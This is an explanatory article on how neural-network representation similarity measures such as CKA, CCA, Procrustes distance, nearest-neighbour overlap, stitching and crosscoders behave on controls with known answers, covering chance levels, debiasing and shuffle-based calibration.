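# Testing representation similarity methods on cases where the answer is known

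## What the comparison methods measure and what a control can test

Representation similarity methods estimate how similar two neural networks, or two layers of one network, are internally. A network passes each input through layers of units, and each unit produces a number called its activation. Researchers compare activations to learn whether separately trained networks end up organised alike, or what further training changed inside a model. Neuroscientists use the same methods to compare networks with brains.

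The methods often disagree, even on basic questions. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, point out that popular methods give different answers about whether two networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations. To decide which method to trust, researchers test them on pairs of representations whose relationship they already know.

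Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a very widely used similarity score, runs from 0 to 1, and a network compared with itself gets 1. In a typical comparison, two networks process the same 1,000 photographs and get 0.6. Whether this means they overlap a good deal depends partly on what two unrelated networks would get. Chance alone produces a positive score, which grows as layers become wide relative to the number of inputs. For this reason, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, call a similarity score "uninterpretable without a baseline". The meaning of 0.6 also depends on what a pair that shares half its structure would get, and the formula for CKA allows more than one answer.

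### From activations to a score

A representation is the matrix $X$ of activations that a layer produces on a set of inputs. It has $n$ rows, one per input, and $d$ columns, one per unit, where $d is the layer's width. The comparison is with a second matrix $Y$, which comes from the other network and has the same inputs in the same order but may have a different width. The formulas assume that every column averages zero, so researchers first subtract each unit's mean.

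Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing networks. Its linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared dot products between every unit of one network and every unit of the other. It also has a second reading. For each network, write down an $n \times n$ table of the dot products between all pairs of inputs, then multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the results. The total is the same. A high CKA therefore means that the inputs which one network treats as alike are, by and large, the inputs which the other treats as alike. The denominator removes the effect of overall scale.

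A CKA of 0.6 can result from different numbers of shared units. Suppose each layer has ten uncorrelated units of equal variance, and six of them are the same in both networks while the other four are unrelated across networks. With enough inputs for chance correlations to vanish, CKA is 0.6. CKA is also 0.6 if the networks share only one of the ten units but that unit has about 3.7 times the variance of each of the others, because CKA weights each direction by the variance along it.

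Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) drops that weighting. It finds the weighted sum of the units in $X$ and the weighted sum of the units in $Y$ that correlate most strongly, and records their correlation $\rho_1$. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the earlier pairs, and continues until the narrower layer has no directions left. The usual score is the average, $\frac{1}{d}\sum_i \rho_i$, where $d$ is the width of the narrower layer, though some researchers average the squared correlations instead. For the two ten-unit cases, CCA gives 0.6 and 0.1.

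In plain CCA a faint, noisy direction counts as much as a dominant one, and two variants try to correct this. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first reduces each representation to its principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, usually keeping enough of them to explain 99 percent of the variance. It then runs CCA on what remains. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the correlations but takes a weighted average:

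$$\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j \lvert\langle h_i, x_j\rangle\rvert$$

Here $h_i$ is the $i$-th weighted sum found in $X$, and $x_j$ holds the activations of unit $j$. A correlation gets more weight when its weighted sum resembles the raw activations. These weights come from $X$ alone, so swapping the two networks can change the score.

The orthogonal Procrustes distance treats each representation as a cloud of $n$ points and measures how far apart the clouds remain after the best rotation or reflection of one onto the other:

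$$\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*$$

The last term uses the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Since this is a distance, 0 means a perfect match. Ding and colleagues first scale both representations to the same size, so the result lies between 0 and 2.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score looks only at who is close to whom. For each input $i$, find its $k$ nearest neighbours in each representation, $S_X(i)$ and $S_Y(i)$, and average the overlap:

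$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lvert S_X(i)\cap S_Y(i)\rvert}{k}$$

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues compared vision models using each image's $k=10$ nearest neighbors among 1,000 images. They had tried CKA and seen only a very weak trend. They also thought CKA was too strict for their purpose, since the precise similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

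### Stitching and sparse dictionaries

Stitching replaces the formula with an experiment. The researcher freezes two trained networks, feeds the output of the early layers of network B into the late layers of network A, and trains only a small joining layer $s$ between them. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the stitching penalty as

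$$\min_{s}\ \mathcal{L}(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ r)-\mathcal{L}(A)$$

where $r$ is the representation from B, $A_{>\ell}$ is everything in A after layer $\ell$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, for instance the error rate on test images. A penalty of 3 percentage points means that replacing A's early layers costs that much accuracy, which is easier to interpret than a drop in CKA from 0.9 to 0.8. The joining layer has to stay simple, since a powerful one could learn the missing computation by itself.

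A sparse autoencoder works on a single model. It approximates each vector of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary: $h(x)\approx b+\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j$, where almost all the $f_j(x)$ are zero for any one input. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has an activation $f_j$ and a direction $d_j$. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one concept that a person can recognise.

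A crosscoder extends this to two models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at the AI company Anthropic. Both models get the same activations $f_j(x)$, but each latent has a separate direction for each model. When one of the two directions shrinks to almost nothing, the latent looks exclusive to the other model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compare a base model with its chat-tuned version and express this as a number between 0 and 1:

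$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right)$$

Latents above 0.9 count as chat-only, those below 0.1 as base-only, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared. How reliable these labels are depends on the training loss.

### What each method ignores

Every comparison method is invariant to some changes by construction, meaning that those changes never affect its score. In a layer with two units, for example, four inputs might produce the activations (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), which form the corners of a low, wide rectangle. Rotating the rectangle by 30 degrees changes every activation but preserves the distances and angles between the inputs. Doubling all the activations changes the distances by a common factor. Multiplying only the second unit by four makes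 the rectangle tall and narrow, with corners at (±2, ±4), and this changes the scores of some methods but not others.

| Method | Original against rotated copy | Original against copy with second unit × 4 |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, SVCCA, PWCCA (1 = match) | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA (1 = match) | 1 | 0.47 |
| Procrustes distance, normalised (0 = match) | 0 | 0.4 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 1 (1 = match) | 1 | 0 |
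| Stitching penalty, linear joining layer (0 = match) | 0 | 0 |

The nearest-neighbour score falls to 0 because each corner's nearest neighbour was the corner above or below it and is now the corner beside it. The CCA and stitching scores do not change, because a linear map can undo the scaling by dividing the second unit by four.

Raghu and colleagues, who proposed SVCCA, argued that a similarity score should ignore any invertible linear map, because the next layer of the network can undo it without changing the output. Kornblith and colleagues disagree because such maps affect training. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns fastest along directions of large variance, and networks trained from different starting weights tend to share those directions. Kornblith and colleagues also prove that a score that ignores all invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between layers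 whose activations have full rank and whose width is at least the number of inputs they are measured on. For example, any two layers of 2,000 units measured on 1,000 images would normally count as equivalent. They reject mutual information for a related reason. It ignores every invertible map, linear or not, so it takes the same value for any two layers in a network whose layers are all invertible.

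*Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), gives the practical rule that a measure can only distinguish representations that are not equivalent under its own invariances. Because CKA ignores rotation, it should return 1 when a representation is compared with a rotated copy, so this comparison is a fair test. A stretched copy is a useful test only once the researcher has decided whether the stretch counts as a difference.

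### Four senses of "shared"

That decision is hard because "shared" can mean several things. The weakest claim is statistical dependence, meaning that one network's activations carry some information about the other's on the same input. Gröger and colleagues test this claim. Their null hypothesis is that two representations have no relationship beyond the statistics each has by itself. They simulate it by shuffling the rows of one representation, so that matching rows no longer come from the same input. Two networks that see the same photographs could easily pass this test without having learned anything similar, because both sets of activations depend on the photographs.

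A claim about geometry is stronger, because it requires the inputs to be arranged similarly in both networks. CKA, Procrustes distance and nearest-neighbour comparisons all address this, but each defines arrangement differently. In crosscoder research, similarity usually means that both models have the same features. Lindsey and colleagues count two features as the same if they are active on the same inputs, even if their directions differ. Two models could therefore share every feature and still differ in geometry, because the lengths of the feature directions and the angles between them can differ.

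The remaining claim is that later layers use the two representations in the same way. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between internal states that carry information, states that hold it in a format other parts of the system could use, and states that actually affect what the system does. Representational similarity analysis, the neuroscience method on which CKA builds, addresses the second kind but doesn't measure downstream effects. Stitching measures these effects because it runs one network's activations through the other's real later layers.

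In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) analyzed two-layer linear networks mathematically and simulated nonlinear ones. They found that networks can have similar representations but compute different functions, and can compute similar functions with different representations. However, networks that tolerate noise in their parameters must adopt task-specific representations. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) studies the same question in nonlinear networks by examining parameter changes that don't alter the network's function.

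Whether two representations match can depend on exactly what is being claimed. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) examines how the language model Gemma4-12B-it adds and subtracts numbers given as text or in images, which makes four conditions. Copying the relevant part of the internal state directly from one condition into another recovered on average 45.5 percent of its causal effect. Applying a single scaled rotation before copying recovered 91.4 percent. The conditions share a geometry but not a set of axes, and an intervention was needed to show that the states serve the same function.

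A control tests only one of these claims. If a pair of networks scores well above its shuffled version, that is evidence of dependence. Testing whether the networks have the same features, or use them in the same way, requires other controls.

### Controls and two opposite errors

A positive control is a pair known to share the property being tested, so a sound method should report that the pair shares it. A negative control is a pair known not to share it. Neither is much use alone, because a method that returned "similar" for everything would pass every positive control.

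Ding and colleagues borrow two terms from statistical testing. Sensitivity means that a measure responds to changes that affect what a network can do, and specificity means that it does not respond to other changes. They define both in terms of detecting dissimilarity, which can confuse a reader who thinks in terms of sharing. Networks trained from different random seeds are assumed to be alike in what matters, so a pair of them is a positive control for sharing but a test of specificity. Deleting important components from a representation tests sensitivity.

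A method can fail a control in two ways. It can report a kind of shared structure that is not there, as when CKA gives a high score to unrelated activations, or it can attribute to only one model something that both have. Minder and colleagues study the second error in crosscoders, where a concept can look like a product of chat-tuning even though the base model already had it.

The meaning of "false positive" depends on what the researcher set out to find. In a test of CKA against shuffled data, a false positive is a finding of similarity that does not exist. In crosscoder work, researchers look for differences, so Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, count as false positives "shared concepts incorrectly identified as exclusive to only one model", along with latents that match no real concept. A reader who applies one literature's definition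 to the other will get a result backwards. Requiring a higher score before declaring two representations similar reduces false findings of similarity but, other things equal, increases false findings of difference.

### Where the known answer comes from

All of this requires a known right answer, and for trained networks there is no general one. In *ReSi*, a benchmark that evaluates 24 similarity measures with six tests, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways to obtain a substitute.

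Grounding by prediction assumes that if two models give different predictions, their representations should differ too. In one test, researchers train ten models that vary only in their random seed, then check whether pairs with a larger gap in accuracy also have less similar representations. The approach requires no theory of where the difference arose, but this is also its weakness, because the gap may come from the final classifier and not from the representation. The inference also works in only one direction, as the earlier survey by Klabunde and colleagues explains. Different outputs imply different representations at some layer, provided the classifier cannot account for the gap, but models with matching outputs may still have different representations.

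In grounding by design, researchers set up the models so that they know in advance which representations should be similar. For example, they train one group of models on correct labels and another on random labels, then require that models within a group score as more similar than models from different groups. Three other tests vary the use of planted shortcuts in the training data, the amount of data augmentation, and the distance between layers of one network. The benchmark's creators acknowledge that these tests depend on the assumption that representations within a group really are more similar.

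Controls depend on that assumption to different degrees. Shuffling the rows of a matrix removes the correspondence between inputs, and adding the same direction to two sets of synthetic activations ensures that both contain it. The answer is less certain for pairs of networks trained from different random seeds. Kornblith and colleagues used such pairs to check whether each layer of one network was most similar to the layer at the same depth in the other. This check relies on an expectation about training rather than on something the experimenter built in. Ding and colleagues started with the same expectation but had to qualify it, because some changes of seed altered how much a simple classifier could read from the representation.

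## Scores that unrelated data receive

The simplest negative control compares two matrices of independently drawn random numbers as if they were activations. Most methods give these matrices a similarity score above 0, even though their corresponding rows are unrelated, and the excess depends on the number of inputs $n$ and the width $d$. A method's chance level is the average score it gives to unrelated representations of a given size.

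### The chance level of CKA

Suppose $X$ and $Y$ both have $n$ rows and $d$ columns, and every entry is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The numerator of linear CKA is the sum of the squared dot products between columns of $X$ and columns of $Y$. The dot product of two unrelated columns averages 0, but its square averages $n$, because the $n$ random products almost never cancel exactly. There are $d^2$ pairs of columns, so the numerator averages $nd^2$.

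The denominator does the same sum inside each matrix. A column's dot product with itself is about $n$, so the $d$ columns together contribute about $dn^2$. The other pairs, roughly $d^2$ of them, contribute $n$ each. This makes $\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F^2$ about $dn^2+d^2n=nd(n+d)$, and $\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2$ about the same. The product of the two norms is then also $nd(n+d)$, and

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd(n+d)}=\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

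With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated matrices get about 0.11 if they have 128 columns, 0.50 if they have 1,024, and 0.89 if they have 8,192. The score of 0.6 on 1,000 photographs, from the start of the previous section, is what two matrices of pure noise would get with 1,500 columns each. If the widths differ, the chance level is the geometric mean of the two separate values:

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_X}{n+d_X}\cdot\frac{d_Y}{n+d_Y}}$$

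In simulations, Gröger and colleagues varied the number of inputs $n$ from 128 to 4,096 and the width $d$ from 128 to 2,048. Uncorrected scores rose with the ratio $d/n$, both for normal data and for two heavier-tailed distributions.

Real activations are less extreme, because the units in a layer correlate with one another and a few directions usually carry most of the variance. The derivation still works if an effective dimension replaces $d$:

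$$\gamma=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component. The effective dimension $\gamma$ equals $d$ if all directions have equal variance, and 1 if one direction has all the variance. On 1,024 inputs, a layer with 8,192 units and an effective dimension of 100 has a chance level of about 0.09. It would be 0.89 if the effective dimension were 8,192. The chance level of a trained network therefore has to be estimated from its activations rather than its architecture, usually by shuffling the activations, as the next section describes.

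The mutual nearest-neighbour score behaves quite differently. If two representations are unrelated, the $k$ nearest neighbours of an input in one of them are a random selection from the other $n-1$ inputs as far as the other representation is concerned. Each has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of also being a neighbour there, so the average overlap is

$$\frac{k}{n-1}.$$

For $k=10$ and 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.01. The formula does not include width, and the researcher can use the same $k$ for every model. Narrow and wide networks therefore have the same baseline on this score, whereas their CKA baselines differ.

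### CCA and the width limit

The problem is worse for canonical correlation analysis. Kornblith and colleagues proved the following theorem, mentioned in the previous section, about scores that are invariant to every invertible linear map. Let $X$ and $Y$ be $n\times d$ matrices, both of rank $n$, and let $s$ be a score such that $s(X,Z)=s(XA,Z)$ for every $Z$ and every invertible $A$. Then $s(X,Z)=s(Y,Z)$.

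The $n$ rows of $X$ span $n$ of the $d$ dimensions, so adding $d-n$ suitable rows gives a square, invertible matrix $X'$. Doing the same for $Y$ gives $Y'$. The matrix $A=X'^{-1}Y'$ is then invertible and satisfies $XA=Y$. Since multiplying by $A$ does not change $s$, $s$ scores $X$ and $Y$ as identical. The proof applies even if $X$ holds a trained network's activations and $Y$ holds noise. Subtracting each unit's mean removes one dimension, so in practice this happens once the width reaches $n-1$.

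When a layer has $n-1$ independent directions, any centred list of $n$ numbers can be written exactly as a weighted sum of its units. Every weighted sum in one network therefore has an identical one in the other, and all the CCA correlations are 1.

Below the limit the score is informative, but unrelated data still receive a high score. CCA first replaces each representation with perpendicular directions of unit length, $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$, and the mean squared correlation is $\lVert Q_Y^{\top}Q_X\rVert_F^2/d_X$, where $X$ is the narrower layer. Two random directions in a space of $n-1$ dimensions have a squared dot product of $1/(n-1)$ on average. Summing over the $d_Xd_Y$ pairs and dividing by $d_X$ gives unrelated data an average score of $d_Y/(n-1)$, or $d/(n-1)$ when both layers have width $d$. The mean of the unsquared correlations is higher.

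| Chance level with 1,024 inputs | d = 128 | d = 1,024 | d = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 0.13 | 1 | 1 |
| CCA, mean correlation | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

These scores are averages, and the best single pair of weighted sums correlates more strongly. With 128 columns, random matrix theory predicts a correlation of about 0.66 for that pair. This would look like a substantial shared feature to anyone who didn't know that both matrices were noise. The mean squared correlation of unrelated data falls to 0.05 at about 20 inputs per unit.

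On unrelated random matrices of modest width, CKA and CCA give similar scores, but on unrelated real activations CCA usually scores higher. Kornblith and colleagues show that CCA's mean squared correlation equals, up to a factor for unequal widths, the CKA of the two representations after each is rescaled to have the same variance in every direction. This rescaling removes the low effective dimension that keeps CKA's chance scores down. SVCCA partly offsets this by dropping the low-variance directions. If it keeps $m$ components in each network, its chance level is about $m/(n-1)$ instead of $d/(n-1)$, although a layer that needs more components to reach 99 percent of its variance then has a higher chance level than its neighbours. PWCCA only reweights the correlations, so it also returns 1 once they all equal 1. Kornblith and colleagues knew that the CCA family was sensitive to the number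 of inputs, so to help it perform better they plotted comparisons on the larger training set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, rather than the test set.

### What debiasing removes

The ratio of width to inputs is especially high in neuroscience, because a brain scan records many locations at once but a volunteer can look at only a limited number of pictures. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, used CKA to compare one random matrix with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns to random matrices with the same number of rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose as columns were added. The formula for unequal widths gives about 0.07 at 10 columns, 0.50 at 1,024 and 0.71 at 250,000. The score levels off near 0.71 because one matrix keeps its 1,024 columns, and it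 would approach 1 only if both matrices widened, although the paper's abstract describes ordinary CKA as reaching its maximum value on random data.

Debiased CKA stayed near 0 over the whole range. The correction is easiest to follow when the numerator is computed by multiplying the two tables of dot products between inputs, $K=XX^{\top}$ and $L=YY^{\top}$, entry by entry and summing the results. The numerator should estimate an average over pairs of different inputs, which measures whether two photographs that are similar in one network tend to be similar in the other. But the diagonal of each table contains every input's dot product with itself. This is the input's squared length, which is never negative, so the diagonal products push the total up whether or not the networks have anything in common.

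For random data, the diagonal entries account for the entire problem. Each is about $d$, so each diagonal product is about $d^2$, and the $n$ products add up to about $nd^2$, which is the whole numerator derived earlier. The off-diagonal products are positive as often as negative and average 0.

The debiased estimator proceeds in four steps.

1. Compute $K$ and $L$ and set their diagonals to zero.
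2. Centre each table again with a formula that allows for the missing diagonal. For $i\neq j$,

$$\tilde K_{ij}=K_{ij}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l}K_{il}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k}K_{kj}+\frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k,l}K_{kl}$$

and the diagonal stays at zero. Ordinary centring would let each input back in through the averages, since every average includes the input itself. After this version, every row still sums to zero.

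3. Multiply $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ entry by entry, add up the results and divide by $n(n-3)$.
4. Do the same for $\tilde K$ with itself and $\tilde L$ with itself, and divide the result of step 3 by the square root of their product.

Debiasing allows the numerator of CKA to be negative, so the score can fall slightly below 0. For unrelated data, this should happen about half the time.

Murphy and colleagues then showed that the difference matters on real recordings. They compared two image-recognition networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with the brain activity of people looking at the same pictures. The functional MRI data covered 720 pictures, and the magnetoencephalography (MEG) data, which record magnetic fields outside the head, covered 1,854. They repeated each comparison with random numbers in place of the brain data, and again with the rows of the brain data shuffled.

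Ordinary CKA rose from the early to the late layers of both networks, but it rose in the same way when the brain data were shuffled, so the rise is not evidence about the brain. The shuffled and unshuffled scores were equal for MEG, and the unshuffled scores were only slightly higher for MRI. Debiased CKA gave 0 for the random and shuffled data. For the unshuffled data, it gave no sign of similarity with MEG and small positive values with MRI. Using it on the MRI data, the team reproduced an older result that early visual areas resemble the lower layers of such networks and later areas resemble the upper ones.

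Murphy and colleagues also shuffled progressively more rows of the MRI data. In the primary visual cortex, where debiased CKA had shown a match, the scores fell gradually. In the left parahippocampal place area, where it had shown none, shuffling made no difference to either version of the score.

Ordinary CKA gave different scores to shuffled brain data and random numbers, even when the random numbers had the same mean and spread at every recording site. The researchers take this as a sign that ordinary CKA responds to some general pattern typical of brain data, but a difference in effective dimension seems enough to explain it. Shuffling the rows preserves the correlations between sites, while drawing each site's numbers independently destroys them. The shuffled data therefore have a lower effective dimension, which lowers their chance level.

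### Other measures on shuffled activations

*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) applies the same control to a larger set of measures. The paper is mainly about a transformation that rescales individual units without changing what the network computes. To check the measures, Armenta shuffled activations from the next-to-last layers of three image classifiers, ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet, on 2,048 inputs.

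Three of the eight measures that produced values gave scores of about zero. Debiased CKA was at most 0.00054. Distance correlation, which compares tables of distances between inputs, was at most 0.024. Representational similarity analysis, which here compares the rank order of such distances, was within 0.007 of zero.

Of the five measures that did not return to zero on shuffled data, only Bures similarity fails. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a match, and it gave shuffled pairs scores between 0.264 and 0.294. The other four are angular CKA, the Procrustes distance, a distance based on matching individual units, and a comparison of the networks' outputs. These are distances or angles, for which 0 means identical, so they should stay away from 0 on shuffled data.

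This failure also affects the Procrustes distance. Bures similarity is $\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*$ divided by the product of the two matrices' Frobenius norms, and the normalised Procrustes distance is 2 minus twice that similarity. Shuffled pairs with a Bures similarity of 0.28 would therefore have a distance of about 1.44, which a reader who knows only that the maximum is 2 would take for partial agreement. Gröger and colleagues also found that the Procrustes baseline changes with width.

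Armenta found Bures similarities of 0.478 to 0.595 between pairs of different architectures, only 1.6 to 2.3 times the shuffled level, and rightly concludes that these scores are weak evidence of anything in common. However, the comparison probably understates how far the scores are above chance. The architecture scores came from 25,000 inputs and the shuffled ones from 2,048, and chance levels fall as inputs are added, so a matched control would likely have been lower.

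### Sampled units

All the tests so far check whether a method gives 0 when the right answer is 0, and debiased CKA passes them. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that this success has led people to overestimate what debiased CKA corrects for. Murphy and colleagues had varied the number of columns, found that the score stayed at 0, and concluded that debiasing made CKA insensitive to the number of units. Chun and colleagues reply that debiasing corrects only for the limited number of inputs. The chance level $d/(n+d)$ goes to 0 if $n$ grows while $d$ stays fixed, which shows that too few inputs caused it.

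Having too few units is a separate problem. An electrode array picks up a small fraction of the cells in a brain region, and the quantity of interest is the CKA that one would get from all of them. With the activity of every unit scaled to the same variance, Chun and colleagues derive the average value of debiased CKA as approximately

$$\frac{\text{true CKA}}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\gamma_X-1}{d_X}\right)\left(1+\frac{\gamma_Y-1}{d_Y}\right)}}$$

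where $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are now the numbers of recorded units, and $\gamma_X$ and $\gamma_Y$ are the effective dimensions of the full populations. The error is a multiplication. If the true value is 0, the result is 0 however few units there are, which is why random matrices can never reveal it. If the true value is anything else, the estimate is too low.

The cause resembles the diagonal problem, but it affects the denominator. In the denominator, a representation is compared with itself, so some pairs match a unit with itself. These pairs agree perfectly, which inflates the denominator. The numerator has no such pairs because its units come from different populations.

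Chun and colleagues tested the formula on a case where the right answer was 1. They drew inputs from a 300-dimensional normal distribution and made each artificial neuron's response a randomly weighted sum of the input's 300 values. Two populations built this way would arrange the inputs identically if one could record infinitely many neurons from each. With 200 neurons from each, the formula predicts a debiased CKA of about 0.40, and with 50 neurons about 0.14. The simulations matched the formula. Their own estimator, which also leaves out the terms that pair a neuron with itself, gave a value close to 1.

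They repeated the test on electrode recordings from two monkeys looking at natural images. They split the electrodes within one brain region of one animal into two groups. The true CKA between these groups is 1 on average, since both sample the same tissue. Ordinary and debiased CKA were both well below 1 and changed with the number of electrodes, while the new estimator stayed close to 1 even with few electrodes. Comparing the two animals with the new estimator gave about 0.6 for V1, the first visual area of the cortex, about 0.45 for the intermediate area V4, and about 0.3 for the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which responds to whole objects.

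The old estimator, debiased CKA, produces some false findings of difference. Chun and colleagues compared how one brain region responds to two categories of object. A low CKA suggests that the region separates them. Debiased CKA was low even in V1, whose cells act as simple filters. The new estimator gave values near 1 in V1 and for pairs of man-made objects in IT, where debiased CKA had also suggested a separation.

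When a researcher records every unit in two layers of artificial networks and asks whether those layers arrange the inputs alike, there are no missing units to correct for, so debiased CKA is the appropriate estimate. The correction matters when one side of the comparison is a brain, or when someone keeps only a random subset of units to save memory. The new estimator still has some bias because it divides one noisy quantity by the square root of the product of two others, but Chun and colleagues found this bias much smaller than the one the estimator removes.

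### Shared structure under noise

Noise can also hide a match when there are plenty of units. Suppose two layers of 1,000 units both contain the same planted signal, which has a variance of 10 along each of ten directions, and each layer adds its own independent noise with a variance of 1 in every direction. With unlimited inputs, their CKA is 0.45. If the signal's variance drops from 10 to 3 along each direction, CKA drops to 0.08, though the layers still share the same ten directions. These scores are correct for the layers' total activity, which is mostly unrelated noise, but far too low as a measure of whether the layers contain the same signal.

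Using a limited number of inputs can also push scores upward. With 1,024 inputs, ordinary CKA for the stronger signal is about 0.65, while debiased CKA stays around 0.45. Shuffling the rows lowers ordinary CKA to about 0.35. CCA is useless here because there are almost as many units (1,000) as inputs. Its mean squared correlation is about 0.98 with or without a shared signal, whereas with unlimited inputs it would be 0.008.

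Gröger and colleagues ran simulations in which they planted a shared signal in a few directions and varied its strength. Their correction, which compares each score with scores from shuffled copies of the data, detected the signal at a rate that rose quickly as the signal got stronger. When the signal was weak, the corrected score was 0. A corrected score of 0 therefore means only that the test did not find a relationship, and one may still exist.

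Noise during training has another effect that is easy to confuse with measurement error. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained pairs of identical networks on separate datasets from the same source. The inputs had 200 dimensions, and the correct output was a fixed weighted sum of them plus random noise. The two networks in each pair therefore learned the same task from different examples with different noise.

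For two-layer linear networks they derived how strongly the learned representations correlate. Let $\alpha$ be the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions, and let SNR be the variance of the true weights divided by the variance of the noise. For $\alpha>1$ the correlation is

$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR}+\frac{1}{\alpha-1}}.$$

With an SNR of 5, this is 0.83 when there are twice as many examples as dimensions and 0.33 when there are 1.1 times as many. It is 0 at $\alpha=1$, where the network is just flexible enough to fit its noisy examples exactly. With fewer examples, it rises again before falling. A separate formula gives 0.36 at $\alpha=0.5$.

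Umar and Laio measured alignment by finding each test input's nearest neighbour in one network and measuring how close that neighbour is in the other. In simulations with 10,000 test inputs, the results followed the theory. Nonlinear networks showed the same dip, though it did not reach 0. So did image classifiers trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10 with some labels replaced at random.

The low scores in this study are correct. The networks fitted different noise and ended up with different representations, which the formula predicts without using any similarity measure. An experimenter who uses two networks trained on the same task as a positive control may therefore greatly overestimate how much they share if the training data were scarce or noisy. Checking that both networks perform equally well is not enough to rule this out, because Umar and Laio found groups of networks with the same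 test error whose internal alignment differed considerably.

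## Shuffled controls and the claim that models converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks are converging on a single statistical model of reality, even when they are trained on different data, objectives, or modalities such as images and text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave. Training data are like the shadows on the wall, and better networks recover more of the world that casts them. In 2026, Gröger and colleagues proposed a narrower hypothesis based on a shuffled control, and several other groups have since disputed their interpretation of the result.

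The main evidence for the original hypothesis compares vision models with language models. Huh's team took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and gave the images to the vision models and the captions to the language models. For each pair of models, they computed the mutual nearest-neighbour score ($k=10$) between every layer of one and every layer of the other, and kept the highest. Language models that predicted text better got higher scores, and so did stronger vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more of 19 classification tasks also resembled one another more. The vision-language scores only reached 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the team left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a major difference.

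CKA contributed little to this evidence because its trend was very weak. In an appendix, Huh and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both networks. The trend was clear with few neighbours and became less conclusive as the number approached all 1,024, at which point the measure is the same as ordinary CKA. A re-analysis of CKA therefore tests the hypothesis more than the original evidence for it.

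### Calibrating a score with shuffles

Gröger and colleagues estimate what chance would produce for the particular pair of representations being compared. Their procedure, permutation calibration, has four steps.

1. Compute the observed score $s_{\text{obs}}$ from $X$ and $Y$.
2. Shuffle the rows of $Y$, so that the caption of a church may now sit beside a picture of a frog, and compute the score again. Repeat this $K$ times, usually 200 to 500.
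3. Sort the $K$ shuffled scores and the observed score into one list, from lowest to highest. The critical value $\tau$ is the entry at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(K+1)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable rate of false alarms, normally 0.05.
4. Rescale the observed score so that $\tau$ becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

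For example, with 19 shuffles the critical value $\tau$ is the 19th of 20 entries. Suppose two networks have a CKA of 0.60 and the highest shuffled score is 0.50. Then $\tau$ is 0.50 and the calibrated score is (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.20. A narrower pair of networks with an observed score of 0.28 and a critical value of 0.10 also gets 0.20. If the first pair had scored 0.49, at least one shuffle would have scored higher, and the pair's calibrated score would be 0.

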